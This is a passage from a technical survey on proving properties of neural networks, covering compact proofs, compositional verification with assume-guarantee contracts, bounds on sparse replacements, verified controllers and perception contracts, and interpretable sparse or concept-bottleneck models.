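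To avoid multiplying out the full matrices, a short proof splits each one into its main patterns and a remainder. It then has to limit how much the product of the four remainders can disturb the scores. For one of the models, Gross and colleagues compared three answers to the question of how far the noise can change the difference between two scores:

| Method | Largest possible disturbance |
|---|---|
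| Compute the product and look | 1.85 |
| Compute the product, then bound it by its singular value | 10.7 |
| Bound each of the four remainders, then multiply the bounds | 43 |

On the same scale, the real pattern raises the score by about 7 from each number to the next. A disturbance of 1.85 cannot put 50 ahead of 51, but one of 10.7 could, and one of 43 could put 45 ahead of 51. The model hasn't changed, but the shortest calculation can no longer rule out these mistakes.

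Multiplying the bounds for separate matrices can overestimate how much they amplify a vector together, because they reach the combined bound only if each matrix most amplifies what the previous one amplified most. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 4 and the second by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they multiply both entries by 0.4, but multiplying their separate bounds gives 16.

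Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. In the small example, a short description shows why the two matrices do not reinforce each other. They found no such description for the remainders in the real model, and the only way to see that the noise stays small was to multiply everything out, which the short proof was meant to avoid. They suspect that the noise in many networks has no short explanation of this kind.

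After four matrices, the bound of 43 is about 23 times the true value. In a deeper network with ten groups of four matrices, if each group loosened the bound by the same factor, the bound would be about 40 trillion times too large.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a kind of ablation that replaces the unexplained part of a model with the worst possible value, which makes proofs a demanding test of an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the proved accuracy was higher for models in which the main pattern was more dominant, though the relation was loose.

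Such a test would help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but contradictory accounts of the same model. They compare four methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and call compact proofs a promising approach. That judgement is about what makes a good explanation, not how the error grows. Gross and colleagues also list limits of their own work. Their models have no MLPs or layer normalisation, they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

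### Tolerances that grow along the chain

Gauderis and colleagues take a more general approach, which they call compositional interpretability. They describe a model as a wiring diagram and the function each box in it computes. An explanation assigns each box a readable statement that has to agree with what the box does. They prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough.

The length includes both the boxes and the wires between them. In the paper's example, a classifier turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. At 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire, a single matrix of 256 weights takes 2,096 bits. A version that computes the animal scores from half of the features and the colour scores from the other half takes 1,744 bits, and it gives a reader two separate parts to understand.

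Gauderis and colleagues require an accurate explanation to reconstruct the components, and write that doing so "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if the reconstructions are exact, since composing the same functions in the same order gives the same result. But Gauderis and colleagues also allow each reconstruction to differ from its component by up to a tolerance ε, and then the claim does not follow.

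Suppose that the tolerance is 0.01 and every reconstruction adds 0.01 to the right result. The error at the end depends on what the components do to the errors they receive:

| After component | Each multiplies by 10 | Each leaves the number unchanged | Each halves the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 111.11 | 0.05 | 0.0194 |

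Every reconstruction in the table is within the tolerance, but the whole is close to the original only in the last two columns and is far from it in the first. If no component can multiply the difference between two inputs by more than L, then after n components the error is at most ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)). Gauderis and colleagues set no limit on how much a component can multiply differences, and give no bound on how the tolerances add up.

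A limit on how much the components stretch errors is not enough if the tolerance applies only to typical inputs. Suppose the second component normally receives whole numbers, and its reconstruction is exact for all of them. If the first reconstruction sends 3.01 instead of 3, the second may output anything, because nobody has checked it on 3.01. In contract terms, the first component's guarantee allows vectors that the second component's precondition excludes.

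One remedy is to set a second tolerance for the whole model, as Gauderis and colleagues do when they rewrite a network as simpler parts. Their comparison of existing methods shows why both tolerances are needed. Methods that must match each component separately miss regularities that span several components, while those that must match only the whole model give no direct support to claims about any one component. Palumbo and colleagues require both kinds of match, so they have to test the whole model as well as its components.

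### Typical cases instead of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead of using the worst case. They cite a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu to formalise the habit of treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

For noise, the worst-case total error can be much larger than the typical total. If 100 small errors are each +1 or −1, the worst total is 100, but if their signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically about 10 in either direction. The same assumptions can be used to estimate the probability of events too rare to find by testing. The chance that the total reaches 60 is about 1 in 1.8 billion, which is quick to calculate, but a test on a million inputs would almost certainly miss it.

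Assuming independence helps much less for error rates, raising the figure for 32 components only from 68% to 72.5%. For the network that checks formulas, it gives an estimated error of 18.6% for the whole program, the same as the worst case to one decimal place, but the measured error was 1.3%. The measured error was lower because the last step ignores most of the failures, which the independence estimate does not account for.

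Assuming that errors are independent can also underestimate the total error. Suppose the 100 errors fall into ten independent groups of ten, and the errors within each group always have the same sign. The total then reaches 100 on about one input in a thousand, whereas with full independence it would almost never happen. Such links between errors are plausible, because self-repair shows that the parts of a network respond to one another.

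The estimate can also fail without any such links if someone searches for bad inputs. With 100 independent errors, the total reaches 40 on only about 4 inputs in 100,000, but someone who tries a million can expect to find about 40 such inputs.

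## Proving a network's properties block by block

A proof can protect against people who search for bad inputs, because it covers every input in a stated region. The region is usually a small neighbourhood of a known input, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 in each colour value. The property to be proved is typically local robustness, which means that the network gives all these images the same label as the photograph.

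Neural network verifiers are programs that look for such proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which eight teams ran their verifiers on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Large networks are hard to verify because many neurons apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so each behaves like an if-statement. If a neuron's input can have either sign within the region, the proof has two cases, and the cases multiply as paths do in a program. Verifiers avoid most of this work with approximate bounds, but they still need a lot of memory.

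### The rule for consecutive blocks

Suppose a network consists of block 1 followed by block 2. A is the region of inputs, G is the set of safe outputs, and S is a set of vectors at the boundary between the blocks. The rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ block 1 ⟨S⟩ and ⟨S⟩ block 2 ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ block 1; block 2 ⟨G⟩.

Block 1 turns any input from A into a vector in S, and block 2 turns every vector in S into an output in G, so the output is safe. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of blocks. This is the non-circular assume-guarantee rule that Cheng and colleagues used for their steering network, except that a verifier rather than a monitor establishes the first premise.

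If someone retrains block 1, only the first premise needs a new proof, as long as the block's outputs still lie in S. The prefix tests of Palumbo and colleagues don't have this advantage.

The difficulty is to find an S that is large enough for the first proof and small enough for the second.

### Two equal values

The simplest choice for S is a box, which gives each entry of the vector its own lowest and highest value. Suppose the input is a number x between −1 and 1. Block 1 outputs (x, x), and block 2 subtracts the second entry from the first, so the true output is always 0.

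The smallest box that contains all the outputs of block 1 lets each entry range from −1 to 1. This box also contains (1, −1), which block 2 turns into 2, and (−1, 1), which it turns into −2, so the two proofs together can show only that the output is between −2 and 2. More computing time would not tighten this bound, because any smaller box would leave out some real outputs. The contract has to record that the two entries are equal. If S is "a = b, and both are between −1 and 1", the proof about block 2 shows that the output is exactly 0.

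*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem. It also describes the wrapping effect, the loss of accuracy from replacing a set that is not a box with a box. This loss can grow at every boundary. Suppose each of eight layers rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees. Together they make a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged. If both coordinates start between −1 and 1, the corners reach 1.41 after the first rotation, and the new box runs from −1.41 to 1.41 in each coordinate. Rotating this larger box gives −2 to 2. After eight layers, the box runs from −16 to 16.

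Keeping a formula for each neuron instead of a range can avoid this loss of precision. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the example of a small network that computes a steering angle, which must not exceed 20. One input, x, is between 4 and 6, and the other, y, is between 1 and 5. Two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The neurons' ranges are 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, and subtracting them gives a range of 0 to 22 for the angle, so the proof fails. But the angle cannot reach 22, because the first neuron is 27 only when both inputs are at their highest, and the second is 5 only when both are at their lowest. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, which is between 6 and 16 and therefore within the limit.

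A better network does not remove the problem for boxes. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

Many verifiers use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by adding a multiple between −1 and 1 of each vector in a fixed list. For x between −1 and 1, the outputs (x, x) form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and one vector, (1, 1), so the difference between the entries is exactly 0. The verifier loses some of this information at the next ReLU, where it can replace ReLU(x) by x/2 + 1/4, with an error of up to 1/4 either way. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x), the verifier gives each its own error, so it allows a difference of up to 0.5 between them although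 the true difference is 0, while boxes would allow a difference of up to 1.

More expressive contracts are also longer. The running vector of the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 entries at each position, so a box needs 1,536 numbers. Recording a range for the difference between every pair of entries would add 294,528 ranges. Cheng and colleagues recorded differences only between neighbouring entries, which keeps the contract short but misses equalities between entries that are far apart.

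### Proposing and loosening a box

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues applied the rule with a tool called CoVeNN, which runs an existing verifier on one block at a time, mainly to save memory. On a graphics processor with 24 GB, the two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, could handle image networks with up to nine residual blocks but ran out of memory at 12, the next size tried.

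CoVeNN takes these steps:

1. Cut the network into blocks. The tool prefers cuts at the start of a layer, cuts that few numbers cross, and cuts late in the network. It makes each block as large as the verifier can manage.
2. Compute a rough box for the output of each block in turn, and check whether the last one proves the property.
3. If it does not, search for inputs that push the values at each cut as low and as high as possible. This gives a narrow box that probably leaves out some outputs.
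4. Propose a box between the rough one and the narrow one, and ask the verifier to prove that the block's outputs stay inside it.
5. If the verifier cannot prove this, loosen the box until it is correct, then try the last block again.

The tool repeats steps 3 to 5 up to four times. In the paper's example, the network has two blocks, two inputs and two outputs, and the property is that the first output is always larger than the second. Two values cross the cut:

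| Box at the cut | First value | Second value | Block 1 stays inside | Block 2 gives a safe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | proved | not proved |
| From the search | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | false | – |
| Proposed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | not proved | – |
| Loosened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | proved | proved |

The failed attempt determines how far to loosen the limit. Suppose the verifier tried to prove that the first value is at least −3, but showed only that the value plus 3 is at least −1. This still proves that the value is at least −4, so −4 becomes the new lower limit.

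### Results for CoVeNN

Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 properties each. Four were ResNets, which classify images, and the properties were local robustness. Three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and rebuild it, and the property was that the rebuilt image stays close to the original when the input changes slightly. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved, with NeuralSAT as the verifier throughout:

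| Network | Layers | Parameters | Whole network | Blocks, rough boxes only | Blocks, refined boxes | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| ResNet, 6 residual blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet, 12 | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ResNet, 18 | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
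| ResNet, 36 | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total (of 140) | | | 14 | 45 | 95 | |

αβ-CROWN proved 11 properties by itself and 59 inside CoVeNN. Duong and colleagues suspect that its weaker results on the VAEs come from poor support for one type of layer.

For the ResNets, most of the gain comes from fitting the problem into memory. CoVeNN didn't split the smallest ResNet and proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT, while NeuralSAT on its own proved nothing on the three larger ones. Refining the boxes doubled the number of properties proved for one ResNet and made no difference for the others, but it was essential for the VAEs. Duong and colleagues deliberately chose networks beyond the reach of existing verifiers, so the ratio of 95 to 14 doesn't measure CoVeNN's advantage on typical benchmarks. The tools left 42 of the 140 properties unsettled, and some of these may be false.

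CoVeNN cuts a network in at most two places and needs boxes only at those cuts. Within a block, the verifier can track how values depend on one another. This avoids most of the loss in the example with eight rotations, which had a box after every layer. But CoVeNN's largest network has about 706,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million. A network as large as GPT-2 would need many more cuts or much larger blocks.

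### Bounds on a layer's sparse replacement

Researchers who interpret language models often examine a sparse replacement for part of a layer, such as a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the running vector, or a transcoder, which approximates an MLP. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to bound the difference between the original and the replacement. They call a replacement δ-equivalent on a set of vectors if every entry of its output is within δ of the corresponding entry of the original's output for every vector in the set.

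A separate set was built for each sentence. The sentence was paraphrased, for example by replacing one word with a synonym, and the model was run on each version. The set is the smallest box around the activations recorded at a chosen word.

The verifier approximates the MLP and the transcoder each by a matrix and an error range, subtracts one matrix from the other, and only then computes a bound. Bounding the two separately and subtracting the ranges would repeat the mistake with (x, x). Suppose the MLP is 5x and the transcoder 4.9x, each with an error of up to 0.1, and x is between −1 and 1. Subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 10.1, while subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x with an error of up to 0.2, so the difference is at most 0.3.

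A proof gives an upper bound on the smallest δ that holds, and a search for counterexamples gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose towards the later layers, so the replacements get worse there, and the rise is not only due to the verifier becoming less precise. The method also handled autoencoders with 131,072 features on Llama 3.2 1B. For one-word synonyms at layer 1 of that model, the median lower bound was 0.055 and the median upper bound was 0.225.

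### Retraining for a tighter proof

Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, penalising the size of the set of possible errors over a box as well as the error at the ordinary activation. The proved bounds became about 90% tighter. On unaltered sentences, the average number of active features also fell from 74.4 to 13.9, which makes the list of active features easier to read, but the autoencoder reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

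Even so, the median bound after retraining was about 50, while the boxes around the paraphrases had a median radius of only 0.69. The contract therefore allows an error many times larger than the differences between paraphrases. The benefit of retraining also depends on the size of the box. In a separate experiment at the same layer, Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same radius:

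| Radius of the box | Median bound, original autoencoder | Median bound, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, retraining made the bound worse.

Tighter bounds did little to show that the features are stable. Of a sentence's 20 strongest features, the verifier could prove for only two or three that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. The box may also contribute, since it contains vectors that no paraphrase produces. In one of their examples, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight strongest features in a Gemma model concern biology. A search found a vector that removed all four from the top eight.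 But the search could move anywhere in the set, so that vector may not correspond to any sentence.

### Fitting the boxes together

Ladner and Althoff propose to extend these proofs to a whole language model:

1. Start with a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases.
2. For each later block, draw a box around the activations observed there.
3. Prove that each block sends every vector in its box into the next block's box.
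4. Prove that each replacement is close to its layer throughout that layer's box.

Step 3 does not yet succeed. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified boxes are about five times too small. The suggested remedies are to give the verifier more time, enlarge the next box, or retrain blocks of the model so that their outputs vary less. Enlarging a box makes the later proofs harder, because the proof for the next block must cover more inputs. It also loosens the bounds on the replacements. In the table above, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median bound for the retrained autoencoder about 190 times.

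If the plan worked, it would show that each replacement matches its layer on the inputs the layer receives in the real model, but not that a model built entirely from replacements behaves like the original. Such a model would pass slightly different vectors from block to block, so each box would also have to be widened to allow for the errors of earlier replacements.

### Circuits that work with any reachable surroundings

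Ablating the rest of the network tests a circuit with only one set of activations outside it. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to work with every set of activations that the rest of the network can produce on a region of inputs. For a given image x, the circuit's output on x must stay within a tolerance of the full network's output when the rest of the network is given its activations from a run on any input z in the region.

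To check this, the verifier is given two linked copies of the network. One copy runs in full on z. The other runs only the circuit on x and takes the activations outside the circuit from the first copy. The verifier then tries to bound the error for all z at once.

The assumption about the rest of the network is precise. If two components outside the circuit always produce equal values, the circuit only has to work when those values are equal. A box, which bounds each value separately, could not guarantee that equality. But the permitted states are defined only by the network itself, so the proof has to examine both copies of the network together. The result is reliable for one part of the network, but the proof is not carried out block by block.

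Hadad and colleagues started with the full network and removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit still met the condition. They compared these circuits with ones found by setting the removed components to their averages:

| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that met the condition | Average size of a proved circuit | Average time to find it |
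|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 56% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 41% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 33% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 63% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

A filter detects a small pattern anywhere in an image. Hadad and colleagues say the digit network has 31 neurons, but its hidden layers of 13 and 11 and its ten outputs add up to 34. All the proved circuits met the condition, as the method guarantees. The ordinary circuits were of similar size and took less than a second to find, but about 40% to 70% of them failed for some state that their surroundings could reach.

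The networks are tiny. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters, and each circuit covers only three images of the same class. The proved circuits for CIFAR-10 keep about 91% of the filters, so they hardly simplify the network. Circuits also grow with the region. A related test on the digits held everything outside the circuit at zero while the input varied, and allowed the correct label's logit to change by up to 2. When the region's radius increased from 0.005 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network.

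Removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind, as in the "exclusive or" example with two copies of p. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions, including that any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. Two components that both output x break this condition, because one can output 1 and the other −1, but never in the same run.

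### Neighbourhoods of known inputs

The contract for `Search` covers every array in ascending order. A contract of the type used in these proofs would cover only arrays close to a particular one, such as 3, 5, 7, and arrays outside that box would need new boxes and new proofs. Covering all possible inputs this way is infeasible. A box of radius 0.01 spans a fiftieth of each pixel's range from 0 to 1, so covering every possible 784-pixel image, the size used here for handwritten digits, would take 50^784 boxes, a number with more than 1,300 digits. Nearly all of these boxes would contain only noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones containing handwritten digits.

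A neighbourhood also leaves out many inputs that people consider equivalent. Shifting a photograph of a bird by one pixel usually changes the colour values along the bird's outline by far more than 0.01, so the shifted photograph is outside the neighbourhood even though it looks the same.

Local robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same near a chosen input, whether or not that answer is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" is therefore locally robust everywhere. Researchers can start from an image that the network classifies correctly, so that robustness guarantees the same correct label for nearby images, but someone has to supply the correct label for each starting image.

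Some useful properties compare two runs. For example, a lender may want to prove that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. At a cut in the network, the contract might be that a certain value is at least as high in the second run as in the first. If each run has its own box and both boxes go from 0 to 1, this relation is lost, just as the equality of the two entries was lost in (x, x). *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes SABRE, a verifier for such properties that divides a proof into cases using relations between neurons. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, SABRE solved 67 problems, while two methods that divided the proof by individual neurons solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR images, the methods that used individual neurons solved more than SABRE.

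## Contracts imposed from outside or built in by training

Someone who verifies a network block by block has to find contracts for the boundaries between blocks, because nobody decided what the values there should mean. The inputs and outputs of the whole network usually have known meanings, so their contract can come from outside. For example, if the inputs are distances and speeds and the output is a steering command, an engineer can write down what the network must do without looking inside it. Researchers have also changed training so that boundaries inside the network are easier to describe.

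### A contract around the whole network

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the car's position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. At each step, a neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

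The proof has two parts, which share a specification ψ:

1. The network satisfies ψ.
2. If any function that satisfies ψ controls the car, the car stays on the road.

This is the rule for procedure calls, with the network as the procedure, so the proof of the second part still holds if an engineer retrains the network.

For the car, ψ requires that if the previous and current readings are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the output is within 1.25 of a target equal to the previous reading minus twice the current one. If the previous reading is 1 and the current one is 2, the target is −3, so the output can be anything between −4.25 and −1.75.

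A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let p0, p1 and p2 be the car's positions at three successive steps, measured from the middle of the road, and let c be the network's output at the middle step. The car moves by its velocity plus the wind, so

p2 = 2 × p1 − p0 + c + (change in the wind).

By ψ, c is the previous reading minus twice the current one, plus a deviation of less than 1.25. Each reading is the true position plus a sensor error, so the positions cancel:

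p2 = (previous sensor error) − 2 × (current sensor error) + (deviation) + (change in the wind).

The four terms are at most 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 1 in size, so the car is less than 3 units from the middle. The next sensor reading is therefore less than 3.25, as ψ assumes at the next step. The network's guarantee thus keeps the car close enough to the middle to satisfy the network's own precondition. This circular argument is sound because the claims about the network and the car are both safety properties.

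Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period, in most cases no more than a few hundred steps according to Daggitt and colleagues. The proof by parts has no time limit, but it requires someone to find ψ.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives ψ from an existing safety proof. The proof shows that every action permitted by a control envelope is safe, where the envelope is a set of rules that permits several actions in each situation. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only under certain conditions. ψ requires the network to choose a permitted action, but only in states that satisfy the proof's invariant, because the car never reaches any others.

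### Vehicle and a drug-dosing device

Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, is a specification language that connects network verifiers with proof assistants. An engineer uses it as follows:

1. Write ψ in Vehicle, together with the number of inputs and outputs of the network.
2. Train the network with a penalty that Vehicle generates from ψ.
3. Run a verifier, Marabou, on queries that Vehicle also generates from ψ.
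4. Export ψ to Rocq, Isabelle, Agda or Imandra. There the network is a function without a visible body, and ψ is an axiom about it.
5. Prove in the proof assistant that every function satisfying ψ makes the whole system safe.

Step 2 only encourages the network to satisfy ψ, much as Ladner and Althoff's retraining encouraged tighter bounds. Step 3 establishes that it does.

Their main case study is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, so ψ requires that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose would cause by itself is at most that limit. If the limit is 40 and the current concentration is 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak.

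Each dose first raises the concentration, which then decays. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The proof is an induction on the number of doses:

1. When the device gives a new dose, the drug from every earlier dose is already declining.
2. The earlier doses together therefore never again contribute more than they do at that moment.
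3. The new dose contributes at most its own peak.
4. By ψ, the sum is at most the limit.

The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses existing libraries for derivatives and exponentials. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, and about 9,000 parameters. Daggitt and colleagues built it to show that some network can satisfy ψ. A network that always returned a dose of 0 would also satisfy ψ, so the theorem rules out an overdose but does not show that the drug helps patients.

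The proof also assumes that the body can be treated as a single volume of blood. The Rocq part holds for any two different positive rates of absorption and elimination, but the engineer gives Marabou particular values, such as 3.5 and 4.5, so a patient with other rates needs another Marabou run. Rocq does not check Marabou's answer, so the proof depends on both Marabou and Vehicle's translation being correct. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, which reveals any later change to the weights.

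*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two more gaps. The first is between the exact real numbers that verifiers such as Marabou reason about and the rounded numbers that networks run on. Other researchers have found inputs that break a proved property once rounding is taken into account. Hoare saw the same problem in machine arithmetic. The second gap is between the quantities in the system's proof and the numbers the network receives. If a yes-or-no input is coded as 1 or 0, a verifier usually checks every value in between, and may report a failure at 0.97, which has no meaning as an input.

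### When the input is an image

Suppose the car in the crosswind finds its position with a camera and a second network. The safety proof needs that network's estimate to be within 0.25 of the true position. A verifier can check the controller's contract because it relates the controller's inputs to its output. The camera network's contract instead relates its output to the car's true position, while its input is a grid of pixel values. Proving it would require a formula describing every image the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather. "The image shows a runway" has no formal statement for the same reason.

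Researchers use perception contracts, which describe a perception network's errors instead of its input images. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) defines the set of estimates the network may return for each true state and set of conditions. The safety proof must hold for every estimate in the set. If the sets include everything the real network returns, every run of the real system is also a run of the simplified system, in which these sets replace the network, so the safety result also applies to the real system.

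The sets, like a box between two blocks, must not be too large. If the position could be wrong by 1 instead of 0.25, the calculation for the car would give 5.25 instead of 3, and the safety proof would fail. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) compares these contracts to the weakest assumptions of assume-guarantee reasoning, because the safety proof determines how much error is acceptable.

Whether the network satisfies its contract is an empirical question. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing and used them in rigorous safety proofs, but checked the networks against them only on recorded inputs and outputs. The proofs are therefore complete, but they assume that the network satisfies its contract, which has only statistical support.

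*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a probabilistic model of the perception network from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then checks whether the guarantee still holds where the system is deployed. Such guarantees must be strict because the network is used so often. If a contract fails on one image in a million, independently each time, and the car processes ten images a second, the chance of at least one failure is about 3.5% per hour. A single failure need not cause an accident, but the guarantee for the controller did not add a risk of failure with each hour of use.

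The failure rate also depends on the conditions. Suppose the contract fails on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones, and 90% of the test images are clear. The average failure rate is 0.59%, far below the rate in fog. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests contracts that vary with the scenario, and perception components that report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. Separate rates for fog and clear weather give a more accurate guarantee, but the system must then recognise which rate applies, and the guarantee is invalid if it chooses the wrong one.

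### Networks with few connections

To replace or check one part of a network, engineers need that part to have its own boundary; a contract at the network's edge is not enough. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream.

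They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model's activations were fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks consists of two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double marks, and the head copies the type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Finding out what else could depend on the components requires examining the other 32. In a dense model with the usual 2,048 channels, a single neuron has 4,096 connections.

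Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and the complete model did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Examining the circuit revealed a missing precondition, a limit on the length of the text, which a good average score on the task would have hidden.

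The zero weights come close to a frame condition, because a neuron with no connection to a channel cannot write to it, whatever the input. The training procedure enforces this. The condition is inexact only because the normalisation step lets a write to one channel slightly rescale what later components read from the others.

Training does not enforce what a channel means. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. Only some components in the quotation circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

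Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested meanings across ordinary text instead of on chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program that predicts where in the text the weight matters. A description passed if restoring the weight only at the predicted places recovered at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They then repeated the test on ten new stretches of text:

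| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the remaining weights in the best model have no reliable description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so it resembles a precondition without a postcondition.

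Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems.

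Researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small maps connecting the two at each layer. These maps resemble the connecting layers used in stitching. When the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. The evidence so far is limited to these two edits on simple tasks.

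### Layers of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network in two parts, and people choose in advance what the values passed between them mean. The first part predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has wings" and "has a long beak", and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone. People label the training examples with the concepts, and training penalises wrong concept predictions.

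The strict version can lose accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to concept lists that omit information the task needs. Suppose a network must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, the second part can be right at most 60% of the time.

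In practice, the first part usually passes on probabilities instead of yes or no, and these can carry more information than whether the concept is present. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated this leakage on the same task with the concepts "4" and "5". For example, a 9 might score 0.06 for "4" because the two look alike, while a 2 scores 0.01. Both scores amount to "not a 4", but the second part can learn that 0.06 indicates an odd digit. The paper found leakage even when the first part was trained beforehand, without reference to the task, and even when the concepts were unrelated to the task.

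*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the scores give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no labels give. In the example, the labels leave one bit of uncertainty for eight of the ten digits, or 0.8 bits on average. If the scores revealed exactly which digits are odd, the leakage would be 0.8 bits.

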